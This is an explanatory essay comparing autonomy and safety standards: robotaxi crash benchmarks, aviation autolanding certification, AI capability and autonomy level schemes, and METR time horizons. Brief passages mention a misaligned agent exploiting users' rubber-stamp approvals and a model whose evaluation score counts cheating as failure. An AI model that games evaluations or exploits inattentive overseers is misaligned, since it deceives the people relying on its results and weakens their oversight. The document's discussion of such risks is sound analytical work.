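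The argument about delay is the strongest of these, but it concerns when to approve the first cars and doesn't justify keeping the same standard for decades. Engineers could also supply the missing definition. Scanlon and colleagues suggest using a reference model that performs at the physical limits of sensing, computing and braking. Such a model would separate crashes that a better machine could avoid from unavoidable ones. Regulators would have to update it as sensors and computers improved.

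### A number instead of a driver

Another option is a statistical standard, like the numerical limits that aviation regulators set for automatic landing. Respondents in Britain suggested requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a record similar to the safest drivers'. Neither depends on how a hypothetical driver would react, and regulators could make the standard stricter over time.

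The main difficulty is gathering enough evidence. If a regulator adopted the EU's figure of one death per ten million hours as a firm limit, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet met it. A thousand cars running ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total. The Department for Transport also objects, in general terms, that nobody will have enough British data when companies apply for approval of the first vehicles.

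In the United States, companies must report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out. Without the mileage, researchers can't calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which is one reason so much of the evidence is about one company.

An automated car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still do worse than a typical driver in a particular situation. According to figures the department cites, over 56.7 million driverless miles Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But Waymo recalled its cars in 2026 for entering closed freeway lanes, which ordinary drivers routinely avoid.

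Averages can also hide an increase in risk for one group. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars doing the same driving would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but more pedestrians would die. The draft British principles are meant to prevent this by requiring cars to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

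Researchers can reveal some of these differences by breaking down the figures by crash type. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues use eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Narrower categories reveal more but contain fewer crashes, so chance affects the results more. A type of crash that happens once in 100 million miles might not appear in the data at all.

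For rare situations, regulators still need simulations and test tracks, where they can stage the same cut-in a thousand times. They could set a minimum standard based on human performance for each type of conflict, and a numerical limit for the whole fleet. The minimum would catch a car that drives past cones, and the limit could become stricter as machines improved. To catch a fast system that reacted a second late, regulators would also need to compare its reaction in the crash with its own test results.

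## Automatic landing in fog too thick for pilots

Airliners have landed automatically with passengers on board since the 1960s, sometimes in fog that hides the runway until just before touchdown. Because pilots' performance is not a useful benchmark in such fog, aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft may touch down in the wrong place and how often its landing equipment may fail.

In a typical automatic landing, the aircraft follows the instrument landing system (ILS), two radio beams from the ground, one aligned with the runway's centre line and one sloping up at about three degrees. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the aircraft's height, and the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown. Many aircraft can also steer themselves along the runway as they slow down.

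### The landing categories

Regulators classify low-visibility landings by decision height and runway visual range (RVR). The decision height is the height at which the pilot must abandon the landing unless the required visual cues, such as runway lights, are in view. The RVR is how far a pilot on the runway could see its lights or markings.

| Category | Decision height | RVR |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft or higher | 1,800 ft or more |
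| II | 100 to 200 ft | 1,000 ft or more |
| III, formerly IIIA | Below 100 ft, or none | 700 ft or more |
| III, formerly IIIB | Below 50 ft, or none | 150 to 700 ft |
| III, formerly IIIC | None | No minimum |

The decision heights for Categories I and II come from EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), and the figures for IIIA come from an older circular by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA dropped Category III's three subcategories in 2011, according to its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), and EASA's current rules don't divide the category either.

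The lowest runway visual range (RVR) at which a US flight may land now depends on the aircraft, the crew's qualifications and the runway's approach equipment, and the most restrictive of these applies. A crew qualified for 300 feet can't land at that RVR if the aircraft's limit is 600. In 2018, the lowest RVR the FAA allowed any US operator was 300 feet, a distance that a jet landing at 140 knots covers in about 1.3 seconds.

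### Comparison with a pilot in clear weather

The current US technical criteria are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which replaced *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) in May 2026. They retain one comparison with a person, requiring an automatic landing to be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing by a pilot who can see the runway. Fog therefore doesn't lower the standard. In UN Regulation 157, by contrast, the simulated driver faces the same situation as the automated car. A manufacturer also can't justify a less safe system by arguing that airlines would use it for only a few landings.

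Pilots who rely on seeing the runway cannot land in thick fog, but a trained pilot can land by hand without that view by following steering commands on a transparent head-up display. The FAA applies the same touchdown limits to these landings as to automatic ones. For a new system, it typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones by pilots of varied experience, because the pilot's performance can also vary.

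### Where the aircraft may touch down

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives the following maximum probabilities per landing. The FAA uses the same averages.

| Outcome | On average | With one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft from the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1 million (beyond 2,700 ft) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 3,000 ft) |
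| Outer wheels more than 70 ft from the centre line | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Forces above the structure's limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing or engine hits the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The centre-line limit assumes a runway 150 feet wide, so wheels at the limit are still five feet from the edge.

To calculate the average, engineers let the aircraft's weight, the wind, the radio beams and other conditions vary as they would in service. For the last column, they hold one condition at its worst value and let the others vary, which can reveal a weakness that barely affects the average. Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place at the maximum permitted weight, and at that weight the aircraft lands too far along the runway once in 10,000 landings. These long landings add only one in 10 million to the average, but their rate at maximum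 weight is ten times the limit in the last column. EASA adjusts the limit for extreme winds according to how often they occur.

Fog isn't on EASA's list of conditions for automatic landing. An autopilot that uses radio beams and a radio altimeter doesn't rely on visibility, so fog doesn't make landing harder for it. EASA mentions a fog model only for simulator tests of head-up displays, where a pilot is flying.

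Wind affects automatic landing much more than fog does. The FAA's test conditions typically include a headwind of at least 25 knots, a crosswind of 15 and a tailwind of 10, and pilots often land airliners by hand in stronger crosswinds. An autopilot can therefore outperform a pilot in fog but have a lower wind limit, and a single ranking against humans would hide that difference. The ground before the runway matters too, because the radio altimeter measures height above whatever is below it, so manufacturers have to examine cases such as a 20-foot sea wall just before the runway.

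### Fail-passive and fail-operational systems

When part of a fail-passive system breaks, the aircraft keeps roughly the same path and attitude, but the system may be unable to finish the landing. The crew then has to climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* describes typical designs with either one autopilot and automatic monitors or two autopilots that the system compares. If two simple autopilots disagree, the comparison reveals a fault but not which autopilot has it.

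A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single failure. It might use three autopilots, so that two still agree when one goes wrong, or two autopilots that each have their own monitoring.

The FAA normally requires a decision height of at least 50 feet for fail-passive systems, with an RVR of at least 600 feet where the aircraft touches down. That is enough visibility for the pilot to check that the aircraft is heading for the right part of the runway, but not enough for an unguided landing. At a steady three-degree descent, a jet at 140 knots would reach the ground about four seconds after passing 50 feet.

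In thicker fog, the crew may see nothing before touchdown, so they can neither check the landing by eye nor take over visually if the autopilot fails. A go-around becomes harder as the aircraft slows on the runway, so steering after touchdown needs a backup too. The FAA's minimum RVRs, in feet, reflect both needs:

| Landing system | Runway steering system | Touchdown area | Middle of runway | Far end |
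|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either type | None | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Fail-passive | Either type | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With fail-passive steering, the pilot needs 400 feet of visibility to keep the aircraft on the runway if the steering fails.

Fail-operational systems have an alert height, which is at most 200 feet in normal use. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew goes around. If it fails below that height, the landing can continue on the remaining equipment, and the system must suppress alerts about the lost backup because they could prompt an unnecessary go-around close to the ground.

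The FAA allows a fail-operational system to fail completely below 200 feet at most once in 10 million landings if the crew gets a warning, and once in a billion if it doesn't. Redundancy makes these rates possible. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours. The last 200 feet take about 16 seconds, so the chance of a failure in that time is about four in 10 million, which is too high. The chance that two independent autopilots both fail in those 16 seconds is about two in 10 trillion.

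That calculation is valid only if the two autopilots fail independently. A software error or the failure of a shared power supply could disable both at once, and an unnoticed fault from earlier in the flight could leave only one working before the landing begins. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to analyse combinations of failures and account for hidden faults.

### From a hundred landings to one in a million

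Using flight tests alone, a manufacturer would need about three million landings, none of them too far along the runway, to show with 95% confidence that such landings happen less than once in a million. Test programmes typically use 100 landings, according to EASA. Engineers use these flights to check a simulation, then use the simulation to estimate how often rare events would happen.

They model the aircraft, the autopilot, the radio beams and the wind, and simulate many landings in randomly varied conditions. They also fly an aircraft with special instruments and compare its path, speed and touchdown points with the simulated ones.

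The match has to be close. Suppose the touchdown points follow a bell curve, with an average of 1,500 feet from the start of the runway and a standard deviation of 240 feet. The aircraft would land beyond the 2,700-foot limit about three times in 10 million landings. If the standard deviation were 270 feet, it would do so about four times in a million and fail. A hundred landings aren't enough to tell these cases apart reliably, because they leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 15% in either direction. The approval therefore depends heavily on whether the engineers have the physics right, especially in conditions that the test flights rarely encountered.

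Regulators limit how far manufacturers can extrapolate from test flights. Flights at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level can support approval up to 8,000 feet, but at 11,000 feet and above, simulation can't extend approval beyond the altitude of the test flights. Manufacturers should also try to fly in the strongest steady wind they want approved. If that wind doesn't occur, EASA may accept four landings in wind at least 80% as strong, provided the system still has enough margin.

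### The go-around and the rest of the approval

A go-around must be possible from any point before touchdown, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength from the pilot. If a go-around starts very low, the wheels may touch the runway, so manufacturers have to show that this is safe too. They typically fly about ten go-arounds and use simulations for other weights and winds. Unlike a robotaxi, an aircraft can't stop and wait, so it also needs enough fuel to try again or reach another airport.

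The FAA allows far more go-arounds than bad landings. Up to 5% of test approaches may end in a go-around below 500 feet, which is 50,000 times the permitted rate of landing too far along the runway. A go-around usually takes extra time and fuel, but a bad landing can destroy the aircraft. If the FAA had combined the two into one success rate, a system could have improved its score by landing when it should have gone around.

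The flight manual has to state that approval of the aircraft does not give an airline permission to use it for Category III landings. The airline needs separate authorisation, which covers crew training, recent practice, maintenance and reports of unsatisfactory approaches. The airport needs suitable lighting, RVR sensors and a protected area around the ILS antennas, because nearby vehicles and aircraft can distort the beams. The conditions for automatic landing, which resemble a car's operational design domain (ODD), therefore include equipment that neither the manufacturer nor the airline controls.

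Automatic landing also combines high capability with limited autonomy. The crew chooses the runway, decides whether to use the system and can disconnect it at any time.

### Why zero-visibility landings did not become routine

A fail-operational aircraft can land and steer along the runway without any outside view, as Category IIIC was meant to allow. But the FAA requires an RVR of at least 300 feet, because pilots have to see well enough to turn off the runway and taxi. It considers 300 feet the lowest generally usable visibility for moving safely on the ground with natural vision. Airports need separate procedures for ground traffic in low visibility, and the FAA (2024) keeps a list of those it has accepted.

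In zero visibility, an aircraft could land perfectly and then block the runway because its crew couldn't find the exit. If it caught fire, rescue crews would have to find it in the same fog. A more accurate autopilot would solve neither problem. The FAA allows for lower visibility limits if better sensors prove effective, but pilots, ground vehicles and rescue crews would all need a way to navigate. Fog that thick is also rare at most airports, so there is probably little commercial reason to equip them all.

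### Differences from AI agents' tasks

Landing is unusually well suited to numerical limits. Regulators agree on what counts as a safe touchdown, one landing is much like another, and engineers understand the physics well enough to simulate flights that nobody has made. An AI agent settling a dispute with a supplier has no such agreed standard, so two competent people might disagree about whether it succeeded. Its developers also can't model the documents and people it will encounter as engineers can model wind.

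Redundancy is also harder to achieve with AI agents. Three copies of the same model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between independent autopilots. An agent that has sent an email or made a payment may also have no equivalent of a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away.

Numerical limits could still work for narrow jobs. A company with an invoice agent could set a very low limit on the share of payments that go to the wrong account, and a much higher limit on the share of invoices that the agent passes to a person. But the company would need to know how often the agent accepts forged invoices, and a test on last year's forgeries might not show this, because forgers change their methods.

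## Two level schemes for AI: rank among humans and the role left to the user

Aviation's numerical limits don't suit a general-purpose AI system, because no single error rate covers tasks as different as drafting a contract and designing a protein. Researchers have therefore written broader scales. One from Google DeepMind ranks AI systems by how many skilled people they outperform, and another from the University of Washington classifies AI agents by the role left to the user.

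### Percentiles of skilled adults

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues rate performance separately from generality, the range of tasks a system can do. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table date from 2023. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision.

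| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online workers doing tasks by hand |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
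| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise its rating. In September 2023 the researchers rated chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. That rating is long out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

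Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks "most" means. They expect a very high percentage but probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. The choice can greatly affect a system's level. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 92 of 100 tasks and the 40th on the other eight. It is Expert if the rule requires 90 tasks, but only Emerging if the rule requires 95, because it doesn't meet the Competent standard on enough tasks.

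Later work has found other gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no formal procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme only lets a system be "narrow" or "general", and they propose five degrees of generality instead.

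The scheme also doesn't match up well with the driving levels that inspired it. SAE's standard is a typically skilled driver, and a car that drove no better than the median driver would be Competent, which is Level 2 on the DeepMind scale. Yet Morris and colleagues expect that an SAE Level 5 car would be Exceptional or Superhuman at its narrow task.

### Above the best human

Morris and colleagues count abilities that people lack altogether as Superhuman. Their examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. They reason that a system with such an ability outperforms everyone.

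Ranking AI against humans gives beyond-human tasks a place on the scale, which SAE's levels don't. However, it sets a very low bar for Level 5 on those tasks. Suppose people can interpret none of a whale's calls, while one program correctly interprets 2% of them and another 90%. Both programs outperform every human, so both are at Level 5.

The difficulty comes from how percentiles work:

percentile = 100 × people who score lower ÷ people in the comparison

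All systems that beat the best person have the same rank among humans. If the best of 1,000 people scores 80 on a test, systems that score 81 and 99 both rank above 100% of the sample.

Morris and colleagues put two chess programs, AlphaZero and Stockfish, in the same Superhuman category, but games between them can still show which is stronger. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the available points, whether the players are people or machines, so ratings can keep rising after machines pass the world champion. Most of the work people give to AI agents has no opponent, so evaluators need some other measure, such as accuracy or cost.

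Even whether a system outperforms everyone is hard to determine, because the top human score depends on how many people are tested. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 158. A system that scores 145 would probably beat everyone in the smaller group but not in the larger one. In DeepMind's 2026 follow-up, Burnell and colleagues considered requiring systems to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

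### Scales that stop at human ability

Two schemes from 2025 end at human level. The OECD published nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, vision and manipulation. At level 5, an AI system can replicate all aspects of the corresponding human ability. The ratings describe AI as of November 2024, and the OECD concedes that the advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the reference human and gives ten abilities equal weight in a score out of 100%. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. Capping each ability at ten points stops a model from making up for a poor memory with exceptional mathematics, but a model that could prove an open conjecture would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did.

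The OECD scales suit their purpose of comparing AI with the abilities people use at work. An employer who wants to know whether software can do a clerk's job has little use for a level beyond the clerk's ability. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a later measure that compares the nine ratings with the requirements of occupations.

Burnell and colleagues replace a single level with a profile of ten faculties, such as perception, reasoning and social cognition. They acknowledge that AI systems already have abilities that people don't, such as perceiving their surroundings by lidar, and leave these abilities for future versions. They still suggest a human standard for one of them, taking in text directly without seeing or touching it. By that standard, an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

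### Scores that go further

A score measured in human standard deviations can keep rising beyond the best person's score. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the human average from a model's score and divides the result by the human standard deviation. The paper applies this method to two models on AIME, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

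| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |

This measure is also limited in two ways. A perfect AIME paper scores only +2.50, so the competition can't measure ability beyond that. And if every person scores zero on a task, the standard deviation is also zero, so any success gives an infinite result.

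Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest capping scores at a value such as +3, which they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". The cap keeps the numbers manageable but hides differences above it. For example, a model that scores +4 in coding and +12 in mathematics would count as perfectly even on their index of unevenness, because both scores become +3.

Genewein and colleagues raise the human standard instead. They describe artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because better tools make people more capable, and experts allowed any technology could build a superintelligence and use it to do the task. The standard specifies the tools and time allowed, but nobody could afford to measure the experts' performance. And it still doesn't distinguish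 between systems that outperform the experts by very different margins.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, which doesn't depend on human performance, to explain what "more intelligent" could mean. The score averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler tasks count for more, because each extra bit in a task's shortest description halves its weight. Two systems that both outperform every human can have different scores, and a task that every system fails adds nothing to any system's score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest description of every task, and Genewein and colleagues don't try to score real systems with it.

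### What the user still does

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale and name its levels after the AI's role. Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, so the two scales are easy to confuse.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Feng and colleagues: the user is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Not included |
| 1 | A tool | An operator |
| 2 | A consultant | A collaborator |
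| 3 | A collaborator | A consultant |
| 4 | An expert | An approver |
| 5 | An agent | An observer |

In the middle column, a person consults the AI, for instance to summarise some documents, while in the right-hand column the agent consults the person. At the top level, Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to ask people for help, whereas Feng and colleagues give the user no way to intervene except an emergency off-switch.

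Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the tasks | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work |
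| Consultant | Leads the research and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on an important action | Approve or reject |
| Observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

Only the interaction changes, which illustrates Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability and environment. A higher level of autonomy isn't always better. For example, a student who wants to learn economics might learn more from a collaborator that leaves the analysis to them.

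The claim is convincing about what developers may choose, but not about which choices will work well. A developer can let a weak agent run unattended, but its mistakes will build up. Morris and colleagues put more weight on how autonomy depends on capability, describing higher levels of autonomy as "unlocked" by capability, though they agree that people may still prefer a lower level. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticises their autonomy levels for describing how people deploy a system rather than its own capacity for self-direction, but Feng and colleagues want a level to describe a deployment choice.

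However, the proposed test mixes capability and autonomy again. In an assisted evaluation, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

If the required rate is 80%, an agent that achieves 65% alone, 72% with approvals and 84% with advice would be at Level 3. If the developer installed a better model that achieved 82% alone, the agent would move to Level 5, even if the developer had not changed when it consults the user. The test also gives no level for impossible tasks, because no amount of help would let the agent pass.

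### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would cap an agent's level. The developer would submit the agent to an independent body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The independent body would run private tests before issuing a certificate.

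A certificate covers one specification and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool that could change a database or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Other developers could use certificates to choose agents that work well together. A team of only Level 1 agents would do nothing until instructed, and a team of Level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

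These conditions cover the agent and its surroundings but not the user's expertise. An agent certified for Level 4 could ask an accountant to approve both a payment and a protein design. The certificate would remain valid for both requests because the model, tools and computer would be the same, though the accountant could judge only the payment.

### A proof and a protein that the user can't assess

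Suppose a research agent at Level 4 gives its user a proof of an unsolved problem and a design for a protein that should bind to a virus. The user is a competent project manager who understands neither.

On the percentile scale, a correct proof would rank the agent above every mathematician who had tried the problem, and an incorrect one would get no credit, so someone has to check the proof before the agent can be ranked. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an approver regardless of how much of the proof they understand, because the agent waits for their yes or no.

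Suppose the agent proposes 100 proteins, of which ten would work, and the user approves 90 without being able to tell which ones would. On average, nine of the approved proteins will work, so the user's approval leaves the success rate at 10%.

Now suppose a laboratory test passes nine of the ten working proteins and two of the others. Nine of the 11 proteins that pass, or about 82%, therefore work. The user can approve all 11 without understanding the chemistry, provided they have good reason to trust the test.

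Software can check proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A referee who needed a week for each would take almost six years to read 300 manuscripts. Lean removes most of that work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. If the statement accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't solve the problem. A mathematician can often check a one-page statement even when the proof runs to thousands of pages, but the project manager would still need a mathematician to do it.

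No tool can verify a protein the way Lean verifies a proof. A binding test shows whether the protein attaches to its target in a dish, but not whether it is safe in a patient. Someone also has to approve making the protein before it can be tested. It would make sense for the user to approve a small, contained experiment first and consider any wider use once the results are in.

A user who hasn't checked the science can still contribute. They may know that the laboratory can't afford the experiment, or that the company has no permission to work with the virus. Their approval is then a real decision about money and permission. It becomes a formality only when others take it as evidence that the science is right.

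Feng and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who stop paying attention, and how a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with the user's, might exploit that inattention. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses a similar risk to one that needs none. Attention alone won't solve the problem here, because a project manager could study the protein for a week and understand it no better.

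Past successes can also mislead users. Morris, Altman and colleagues warn that people may overestimate a model's weaker abilities after seeing its strongest ones. A user whose agent has produced 20 computer-checked proofs might reasonably trust the next one, but those proofs are little evidence of how reliable its work on proteins is.

Feng and colleagues suggest that involving users when information is too complex for them may introduce errors that a Level 5 agent would avoid. That is a fair argument against letting the project manager edit the protein, but it doesn't make observation safe, because someone who can't assess a design is unlikely to recognise from a log when to press the off-switch. Feng and colleagues' other condition for Level 5, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world, is more useful. The agent could work alone inside it, and only designs that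 passed an independent test would come out.

### Scales modelled on the driving levels

Some scales adapt SAE's levels for AI agents more directly, including the one proposed in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). Reavis, who is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents it as an invitation to discussion rather than a finished standard.

| Level | What people do |
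|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Carry out every action |
| 1. Assisted | Approve each action |
| 2. Supervised | Approve a plan or batch of actions |
| 3. Conditional | Set boundaries and handle cases outside them |
| 4. High autonomy | Watch for anomalies and intervene |
| 5. Full autonomy | Give only strategic oversight |

The scale keeps SAE's six numbers and several of its names but changes some of their meanings. An SAE Level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself, whereas a Level 4 agent on this scale relies on people who monitor it, possibly around the clock, and can shut it down quickly. In this respect the agent is closer to an SAE Level 2 car, whose driver has to catch whatever the system misses.

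At SAE's top level, the car can drive almost anywhere but still goes where its passenger asks. Reavis's Level 5 agent, which he considers unsuitable for businesses today, can set its own goals and may modify its own behaviour. His scale also drops SAE's comparison with a typical human, so it has no ceiling at human ability. However, its level numbers don't indicate how well an agent works.

The most important omission is the operational design domain (ODD), a term Reavis never uses. The nearest equivalent is the set of boundaries at Level 3, such as allowing an agent to approve expenses up to $1,000 or to change development systems but not live ones. These boundaries are permissions. An ODD for the expenses agent, like the one for the invoice agent, would also have to cover the data it can handle, such as languages, currencies and types of receipt. For example, the agent could be permitted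 to approve an $800 claim even though it is far from competent to assess the handwritten Portuguese receipt.

Level 4 removes even the narrow boundaries, so the label doesn't indicate what the agent can do or where. SAE, by contrast, requires a Level 4 feature's description to include its ODD. Reavis does propose a separate table that matches safeguards to types of action, such as extra controls on payments. He also asks whether one agent should have different levels for different actions. SAE settled a similar question by assigning levels to features instead of whole cars.

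Reavis wants software to enforce each level, for example by blocking an action outside the agent's boundaries, whereas SAE's levels carry no requirements. He also suggests that an agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong, so that a person has to approve every action.

That is a sensible fallback for an agent that edits configuration files, if an engineer is there to read the changes. For the protein agent, it would send the project manager dozens of technical requests instead of one. It would be safer to stop new experiments and keep existing samples sealed until a specialist could look at them. Mirsky's scale, which also runs from L0 to L5, is closer to SAE here, since an L3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence. But the person who receives the handover needs the competence the agent lacks, or at least access to a test that works.

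## Measuring AI agents by human working time and beyond it

A percentile level indicates what share of people an AI system outperforms, but not how large a task it can finish. METR measures the size of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

A four-hour time horizon means that an agent has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for four hours, which would be a matter of autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

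### From timed attempts to a curve

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers first timed skilled people on tasks such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which took nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trades, which took eight hours. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is 4 hours 40 minutes because the slowest time affects it more.

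Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded its successes and failures. Where a task had a score instead of a pass or fail, they set a pass mark based on human performance. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

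chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(slope × doublings))

Here "doublings" is the number of times the 50% horizon must double to reach the task's length. It is negative for tasks shorter than the horizon. Each agent has its own fitted horizon and slope.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a 16-hour task is two doublings above its horizon, so its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Its chance rises to 80% when the task is about 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which is 48 minutes.

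| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 4% |

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ in reliability. Another agent with a four-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 108 minutes, making it the better choice for short jobs but the worse one for long jobs. In the 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

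An agent with an even chance on four-hour tasks may also succeed reliably on some of them and fail reliably on others. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again on a task in the second group would not help.

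Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. The curve in the example reaches 99% at about 71 seconds, but there would be little evidence for that figure. According to a note on the method's limits by one of the study's main authors (METR, January 2026), measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of them would have to be free of errors. If mistakes in the setup made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

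### From two seconds to a working week

The 2025 study covered models released since 2019. The 50% horizon was two seconds for the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-2, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The researchers were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

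Growth has been faster since then. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He estimates the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month in a little over seven months. The 2025 study's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029.

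| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval where known) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40 hours), with cheating counted as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

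The intervals are wide because METR had too few long tasks. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1, but by February METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new version as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models were succeeding at almost everything in it. According to The Decoder, only five of the new version's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them raises an agent's success rate in that range by 20 percentage points.

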